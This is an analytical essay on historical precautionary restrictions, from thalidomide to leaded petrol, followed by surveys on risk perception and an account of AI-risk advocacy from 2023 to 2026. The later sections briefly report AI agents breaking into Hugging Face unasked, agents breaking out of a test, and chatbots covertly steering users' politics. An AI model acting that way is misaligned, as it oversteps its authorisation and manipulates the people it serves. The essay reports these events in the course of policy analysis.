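Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier, thought the evidence that thalidomide was safe was poor. She declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period, and did so again each time the company sent more evidence. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about patients who had developed numb hands and feet after taking the drug for months. She then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. She had no sign that it harmed babies, but suspected that a drug that damaged adults' nerves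 might also harm a fetus.

In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies being born with missing or shortened limbs. Its maker, Grünenthal, withdrew the drug that month and the British distributor followed in early December, but sales continued in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until that September. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had severe defects, and about 40% of them died in infancy. Seventeen were born in the United States, where the drug had not been approved but a company had been giving samples to doctors.

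About 5,000 of the babies harmed by thalidomide were West German, out of some 4 million births there while the drug was on sale. At that rate, a year of American sales would have harmed roughly 5,000 more. Kelsey's caution did little harm, since Americans could take other sedatives.

Thalidomide later proved useful, and the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Congress's wider response to the disaster, a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that every new drug worked, is more controversial. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs, though the number was already falling and some of the missing drugs may have been useless.

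### The polio vaccine of 1955

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. The American government licensed it on 12 April 1955, hours after researchers announced that it had worked in a very large trial. Two weeks later doctors reported that several vaccinated children had become paralysed, usually starting in the injected limb. All had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California.

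On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and in early May he halted all polio vaccination while inspectors checked every manufacturer. Some of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people, including relatives and neighbours who caught polio from vaccinated children, and killed ten.

The wider halt was reasonable because other companies had also found live virus in some of their batches. Clumps of material had shielded virus from the formaldehyde, so officials required better filtering and more sensitive tests. Vaccination resumed within weeks, and polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

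In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, tested samples of Cutter's polio vaccine on monkeys, and some became paralysed. She told her superiors, but the committee that recommended the licence never heard about it, and the vaccine went on to paralyse children.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe took similar steps.

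In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning by more than a third each spring. Scientists still disagreed about the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required countries to halve production of the main CFCs by about 1999 and described these controls as precautionary. Two weeks later researchers announced that aircraft measurements had implicated chlorine from CFCs.

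CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and nobody can remove them, so Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices favoured acting early. The treaty called for regular expert reviews. Governments used these to turn the cuts into a full ban, with longer deadlines for poorer countries and temporary exemptions for products such as asthma inhalers. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had supported international limits since 1986 because it expected to sell substitutes.

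Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action on CFCs since 1987 has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures depend on assumptions about how much CFC use would have grown without that action, but avoiding even a tenth as many cases would be a large benefit. The main substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

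### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers worldwide to hold off on adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that did not naturally have them, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. Other gene-splicing work could continue, though they urged care with experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria.

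About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause. They matched the safety measures to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. Scientists would still not attempt the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated, including from tests in which bacteria carrying a mouse tumour virus very rarely infected mice.

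Judged by its outcome, the warning in Berg's letter was a false alarm, and James Watson later regretted signing it. But it did little harm. It delayed two kinds of experiment by about seven months and led to a few years of extra precautions, and bacteria were making human insulin by 1978. A possible longer-term harm is that the American rules applied to a technique instead of to dangerous products, which may have made it easier for the EU to do the same in its 1990 law.

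### Food irradiation

Gamma rays, X-rays and electron beams kill bacteria and insects in food without making the food radioactive. The FDA approved irradiated wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in the early 1960s. In 1968 it withdrew its approval for bacon because, in some studies, animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no other food until 1983.

A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat. The FDA then examined more than 400 animal studies and found only five good enough to support a decision on their own. The agency allowed irradiated spices in 1983, and later fruit, poultry and red meat, but required labels on whole foods. Hansen and Tickner call the warnings a false alarm only for consumers' health, because they could not rule out dangers to workers or the theft of radioactive material.

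They consider the 1968 withdrawal reasonable given what the FDA knew, which seems fair. They also argue that the mistake had little effect on consumers because cleaner processing could achieve the same result. This is less convincing, because food poisoning remains common in countries with strict hygiene rules. In 2001 Robert Tauxe of the CDC estimated that irradiating half of America's poultry, minced beef, pork and processed meat would prevent about 350 deaths a year.

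The FDA's delay caused few of those deaths, however. Shops sold very little irradiated meat even after the FDA allowed it, and many shoppers still avoid it. Some campaigners opposed irradiation because they saw it as a cover for dirty meat plants, and the word reminds people of nuclear accidents.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Target | Did people know how it caused harm? | Could tests settle it? | Substitutes | Who mainly bore the cost of caution | How could the restriction end? |
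|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | One drug | No | Yes | Other sedatives | The company | With adequate safety data |
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | One company's vaccine, then all for a few weeks | Yes | Yes, in weeks | None | Children waiting for vaccine | When batches passed better tests |
| CFCs | Named chemicals | Largely | Yes, over years | Few at first | Manufacturers and users | Through regular expert reviews |
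| Gene splicing, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Only in theory | Yes | Other experiments | The scientists who asked for the pause | At a planned conference |
| Food irradiation | One food, then new uses generally | No | Yes, slowly | Hygiene and cooking | People with food poisoning | One food at a time |
| Nuclear power | A whole technology | Yes | Not for rare accidents | Mostly coal | People living near coal plants | Usually unstated |
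| GM crops | A whole technique | Not for most claims | Only one product at a time | Ordinary seeds | Farmers and malnourished children | Unstated or vague |
| Vaccine scares | One vaccine | No | Yes, with large studies | Usually none | Children who caught the disease | Often vague |

Most of the justified cautions were narrow and had a way to end. Opponents of nuclear power and GM crops opposed whole technologies and seldom said what evidence would satisfy them. The harm from delay also fell on different people. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide mainly hurt a drug company, and the scientists who asked for the gene-splicing pause delayed their own work. The people harmed by Germany's reactor closures and India's halt on Bt brinjal had little say in those decisions.

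### Where the pattern breaks

The claims behind the vaccine scares were also narrow, but they were false. Wakefield blamed the MMR vaccine for autism. A narrow claim is easier to check than a broad one, though no more likely to be true. Researchers could test Wakefield's claim by comparing autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, whereas no single study could show whether GM crops as a whole are safe.

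Knowing how a technology could cause harm is also a poor guide to whether a warning will prove right. Engineers in the 1970s understood how a reactor could release radiation, yet most countries would have been better off with more reactors and less coal. When thalidomide was harming children, nobody knew how it damaged limbs, and scientists did not identify the protein it binds to until 2010. If regulators had waited for an explanation before acting, many more children would have been harmed.

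The 1955 halt to polio vaccination is an exception in that families had no other vaccine and the summer polio season was about to begin. It was still justified because it was short and the contaminated vaccine was paralysing children. A delay of several years, as in the Swedish whooping cough case, would have done great harm.

Broad opposition is sometimes right. Asbestos campaigners wanted to ban the material entirely, and the evidence came to support them, even though some asbestos products release far fewer fibres than others.

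A restriction with a clear end can also end too soon, as with leaded petrol. After several workers making the lead additive died in 1924, its manufacturer suspended sales and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. The committee compared garage workers and drivers who handled leaded petrol with others who did not. After seven months it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but asked the government to keep studying the risk. The government left most of that research to the industry, and sales resumed in 1926.

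The pause on leaded petrol had a narrow target, an independent review and a quick decision, much like the vaccine pauses that worked well. But seven months was too short to detect slow poisoning, and the review committee had not studied children. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

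## Surveys and experiments: whether a warning about one danger turns people against the whole

The warnings that proved right mostly concerned one drug, one chemical or one kind of experiment. But people may take a narrow warning as a reason to reject the whole technology. Someone who hears that an AI system could help a terrorist make a virus might want the government to test such systems before release, or might want nothing to do with AI. After the 2021 vaccine pauses, people mostly lost confidence in the paused vaccine, not the others. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in attitudes to nuclear power, GM food, protest groups and AI.

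### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, and so did a group of students. Fifteen professional risk assessors put it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year.

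The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll on the list for an ordinary year, but thought a disastrous year could be far worse. In later surveys, Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity accounted for much of the difference in how people saw hazards. People dread a hazard if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once and falls on those who did not choose it. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

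The League members still feared radiation from a power station much more than radiation from a hospital. They ranked X-rays 22nd, while the professionals ranked them seventh.

Within a single technology, though, a warning about risks can also change how people see the benefits. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues gave people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who read only that the risk was high often lowered their estimate of the benefits too, although the text did not mention benefits. Slovic's explanation is that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. In the threshold formula, a warning about H can make B look smaller even when B has not changed.

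### Opponents who say evidence does not matter

A false alarm is harder to correct if people come to oppose a technology on principle. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, analysed a 2013 survey of 859 American adults. Of those who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called them absolutists and found that they were more easily disgusted than other respondents, both by GM food and in general.

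The pattern is at least as strong in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin classed 93% of French opponents and 87% of German opponents as insensitive to consequences in their 2025 paper *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, based on 1,599 people in three countries.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the American data and reached a different conclusion. Perceived harm predicted support for legal restrictions on GM food far better than disgust did, and its link with support was even stronger among the absolutists than among other opponents. Gray and Schein argue that people who believe a food causes cancer cannot seriously imagine a version with great benefits and hardly any risk, so their answers about such a food are weak evidence of how they would respond to a real one.

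People seem to agree easily with the absolutist wording. When Scott and colleagues asked the same people about fishing that kills dolphins, 72% took the absolutist position. Europeans accept insulin from GM bacteria, which also suggests that opposition to GM food is less absolute than the answers imply. But someone who is sure that GM food is harmful and distrusts any study to the contrary is about as hard to persuade as a true absolutist.

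### Compulsory labels in Vermont

Food companies and many scientists opposed compulsory GM labels because they thought shoppers would read them as warnings. Vermont's labelling law, which took effect in July 2016, provided a test of this. The labels said only that a food was produced, or partially produced, with genetic engineering. A federal law overrode Vermont's within weeks, but many labels stayed on the shelves for months.

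Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared telephone surveys in Vermont with online surveys in the rest of the United States, with 7,871 responses in total. The Vermont survey asked whether people supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, and the national one asked how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Both used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most hostile to GM food. Scores on the two scales cannot be compared directly, but each scale can show a change over time.

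| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, with labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, with labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, while the national average barely changed. Relative to the rest of the country, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points, or about 7%.

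Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall, rests on the assumption that opposition in Vermont, which had been rising, would have kept rising without the labels. Even the 7% depends heavily on the high reading in March 2016 and the low one that November. In March 2017 both averages were almost the same as three years earlier. Some large manufacturers had also put labels on food sold nationwide, so many people in the comparison group had seen them too. The safest conclusion is that the labels did not frighten people, but it is much less certain that they reassured anyone.

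Even that result surprised Lusk, an economist who had expected the labels to act as warnings. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) quotes the view that this concern is "likely misplaced". Laboratory studies had given the concern some support. In a 2013 experiment, Jura Liaukonyte and colleagues found that people would pay less for food labeled as containing an ingredient they disliked. But laboratory participants have little to look at except the label, which shoppers may never notice.

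Labels can also restrict a product without changing anyone's opinion. The economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère argued in 2003 that manufacturers would switch ingredients to avoid compulsory labels, leaving shoppers with less choice. European supermarkets did something close to this. The Vermont surveys measured what shoppers thought, so they could not detect this effect.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

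A group that wants to abolish a technology may make a group with modest demands look either just as extreme or reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the second experiment, participants first read about an invented climate group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers also varied its aim, which was either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

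Support for the moderate group averaged 73 points out of 100 among people who had read about violent tactics and 69 among those who had not. The other group's aim made no significant difference to this support. The violent group lost support, but people's views on climate policy did not change. An experiment on animal rights groups gave similar results, including a small gain for the moderates.

This evidence suggests that a group that wants to halt all AI would not damage one that wants safety tests merely by asking for more. But the experimental setting favoured the moderates, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the groups one after the other, which invites comparison, and no opponent told them that the two were really the same, as lobbyists would have good reason to do.

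Other results are less favourable. In three earlier experiments, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found that actions such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found mixed results in two experiments with 485 and 455 people. Whether moderates gain probably depends on whether the public can tell them apart from the radicals.

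### Warnings about AI

Some researchers complain that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe and others about present harms. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. These results do not settle whether either kind of headline made people reject AI in general.

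In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, showing some of them a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI. Among those who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

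The effect on particular policies was less predictable. All the statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. People who read the pessimistic statement were keener to tax robots than those who read the optimistic one. Reading about the danger seems to have made people want something done without giving them a clear idea of what.

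*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gives better evidence that a warning about one problem can affect views of a technology more generally. Among 2,142 Americans, messages about AI's environmental harm raised support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies to adopt AI. Positive messages had the opposite effects. The lower support for subsidies is partly a sensible response to the warning, since wider use of AI would need more electricity.

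People seem to keep some other dangers separate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who objected on principle to machines that kill without human control were no more opposed than others to military AI overall. People who thought AI riskier were, if anything, more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they also thought it more powerful. These are correlations, so they cannot show what a new warning would do.

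Extinction also appears to be a weak message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children worked best and warnings about extinction worst. Campaigners who want wide support therefore have a reason to combine dangers, though they disagree about whether they should. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, moves on to OpenAI agents breaking out of a test, and ends with catastrophe. Dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial as they listen, help refine a message but are a poor guide to public opinion. Still, a campaign that followed this advice would make it harder for people to consider the dangers separately.

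### What the polls ask

Most American polls on AI measure whether people think it is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) asked this in a poll for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% had said "too fast" in an earlier poll that month, so a difference of a few points means little. The most recent figures are in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on a survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the answer options.

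Two other pollsters asked about particular rules or uses. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters with questions specifically about the most powerful systems. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March.

| Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | Speed of AI's advance | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
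| AP-NORC, September | Speed of AI's development in the US | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June | National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% in favour |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | Government regulation of AI | 65% too little |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | AI's effect on medical research | 57% expect it to be positive |

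People could answer "too fast" because they want safety tests, worry about losing work, or would like AI to disappear. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose that answer, but about half of all adults also thought it was very or extremely important for the government to promote innovation.

The Annenberg figures are more useful here because the same people answered both questions. If 65% want more regulation and 57% expect AI to help medical research, at least 22% hold both views. People can also dislike AI and keep using it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened.

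In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for oversight of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time, ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The off-switch question asked people to agree or disagree, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and few would object to an off switch if its drawbacks aren't mentioned. Even so, a majority backed oversight in every version, which suggests that many Americans would accept rules for the most powerful systems without wanting to give up AI.

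### What a short survey cannot measure

People in an experiment have to read the warning, but elsewhere they can scroll past it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field test in which chatbots tried to shift users' politics without their noticing. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate persuasion, because chatbots cannot force people into a political conversation. Survey experiments may also overstate the effect of headlines about AI.

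Experiments could also understate the effect. Most participants had been hearing warnings about AI for years, so researchers can measure only what one more warning adds. Longer exposure may have a larger effect. At a talk on AI and extinction at Harvard in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk among 89 people who answered a survey rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They had chosen to attend, so the general public would probably respond less. The survey also had no comparison group and did not test whether the change lasted.

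Averages can also hide changes of opinion among the few people a campaign depends on. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% signed. That 3% could move from supporting a targeted restriction to opposing the technology as a whole while the average hardly changed. Europe's halt on new GM crops needed only five governments, with supermarkets and a fairly small number of activists pressing in the same direction.

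Opinion can also soften without any loosening of the rules. In the EU's Eurobarometer survey, 66% of Europeans said in 2010 that they worried about GM ingredients in food, and 27% named them as a concern in 2019. The EU did not loosen its rules on GM crops in those nine years. Part of the fall comes from a change in the question, since people in 2019 had to pick their main concerns from a list.

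## AI risk advocacy since 2023: what it asked for and how others responded

A campaign succeeds if it changes what companies build and what governments allow, which opinion surveys don't measure. People worried about AI have published specific demands since 2023, so we can compare those demands with what companies and governments did.

### The six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on sale. More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had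 signed the letter by the end of the month.

The proposed pause was a targeted restriction with an approximate end date, which is more than most opponents of nuclear power or GM crops offered. It was less clear what would make it safe to resume. The institute hoped companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, but conceded that the government oversight it also wanted would take longer than six months.

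The institute cited the Asilomar conference on gene splicing as a precedent. But Paul Berg and his colleagues had paused only a few kinds of their own experiments, while most signatories in 2023 were asking other people to stop. No laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed, launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks they were right not to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the proposal made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way, and Amodei compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the drug example, this would be a year's delay without a trial. His argument is persuasive about research on the models themselves, but governments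 could have used the time to hire experts and write rules, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

Amodei also thinks the alarm of those years did some damage. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a January essay in which he complained that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction. He wrote that attention then shifted to AI's opportunities while the real danger was getting closer. Such a shift would be expected if early warnings had made later ones less credible, but this is one executive's impression, and the shift also coincided with AI becoming useful to many more people.

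### PauseAI and a ban with two conditions

PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a worldwide pause, with no fixed end, on training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee that the systems were safe. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in scans, would be exempt. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train the more powerful general systems.

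The proposal shows how hard it is to define a targeted restriction by size. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if, for example, its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That covered very few models in early 2023, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The proposal also suggests that the new agency approve any training run above about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some models that run on a phone are larger than that. PauseAI (2025) drops GPT-4 from the headline demand and asks for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", which still applies as models improve but is vaguer.

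In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, on superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. Daron Acemoglu, whose model of slow adoption appeared in the section on theory, also signed.

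Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposed prohibition on superintelligence was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But its two conditions closely resemble those India's environment minister set for Bt brinjal in 2010, when he asked for studies that would satisfy both the public and scientists. Nobody has met those conditions in 16 years. The cases differ in that Bt brinjal was ready to plant, while superintelligence did not exist, and the signatories said they wanted AI tools for medicine, energy and education to continue.

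Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The laboratories ask to slow down

In 2026 the demand began to come from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They worried that companies were close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because no country or company could slow the whole field on its own. They wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

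Two months later the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier left OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his essay within days. In January he had written that substantially slowing the technology was unrealistic because authoritarian countries would carry on. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

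The break-in did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. That is a forecast, and he has an interest in people believing that AI is powerful. The break-in is much better evidence than the arguments of 2023, because agents did the kind of thing that people had only predicted.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for the same reason. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law restricts agreements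 between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones.

He stresses that this would slow progress without halting training. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, since researchers can learn a lot from current models about how AI goes wrong. The delay would now come with a trial, which answers his objection to the 2023 letter.

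Leaders of rival companies agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. No reactor manufacturer in the 1970s and no seed company in the 1990s made a comparable request. However, agreement is far from an actual slowdown, and none of the three said how large a slowdown should be.

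### A request to the courts

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites the companies' own warnings that AI could one day destroy humanity.

The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices of almost any kind. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing self-improving AI and superintelligence. The groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work, which matters because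 private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

One of the four is Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Its Critical Mass project campaigned against nuclear power from the 1970s. Earlier objectors also went to court to slow the Calvert Cliffs reactor in 1971 and to stop Golden Rice in the Philippines. In the title of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen describes the target as AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. An order against all new models would cover far more, and might block a safer replacement for a dangerous model.

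| Demand | What would stop or slow | What would end it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months or more | No laboratory paused |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems, worldwide | Proof of safety and democratic control | No treaty |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | No prohibition |
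| Amodei's essay, 2026 | The rate at which models improve | Safety work catching up | Rivals agree in principle |
| Lawsuit, 2026 | New models from five companies | For the court to decide | Case pending |

### Opposition with other aims

Many people who want to restrict AI are mainly worried about something other than catastrophe. Opposition to data centres is the clearest example. Residents object to their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, and in December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

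Data centres are more like reactors than AI models are. A company needs land, power and local permission for each one, so a small group can stop a very large investment. Data centres also serve every use of AI at once, so blocking one slows medical research as much as the development of dangerous agents. The company may also build elsewhere, on a grid that burns more coal.

Schools have restricted AI more selectively, limiting its use by students but not by adults. In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported. If the concerns behind these rules prove unfounded, students will have missed some useful tutoring, but the districts can reverse the rules within a term.

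Workers have also won limits on AI without opposing the technology. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract lets them use AI if the studio agrees but stops studios from requiring it. The limit expires with the contract, so the two sides have to reconsider it every few years.

### The response from Washington and the industry

On the day Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let less scrupulous rivals catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". In regulatory capture, established companies use rules to keep out competitors.

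That suspicion is reasonable. The high cost of approving a GM trait has helped a few large seed companies keep control of their market, and AI companies could benefit from expensive rules in the same way. But Sacks also proposed a fair test, and there is some evidence on it. Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators without waiting for a law. By November, OpenAI had evaluators whom Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) called "somewhat embedded". The companies have moved somewhat on checking, but not yet on speed.

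The point about rivals is stronger, and Amodei partly accepts it. He says democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way. If a less careful developer took the lead, that would be a form of substitution harm, like the harm from using coal in place of nuclear power. But a lead of several months is still enough for several months of safety work.

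In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that respected people were doing a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories, which he said discouraged the investment that would make AI safer. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, so it would lose more than almost any other company from a pause. Safety research does need money and powerful models, but investment has risen enormously, which makes Huang's claim harder to believe.

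Trump's position changed more than once. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that on the weekend of Amodei's essay he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In October he announced a task force on the subject, and in early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed any form of robust regulation.

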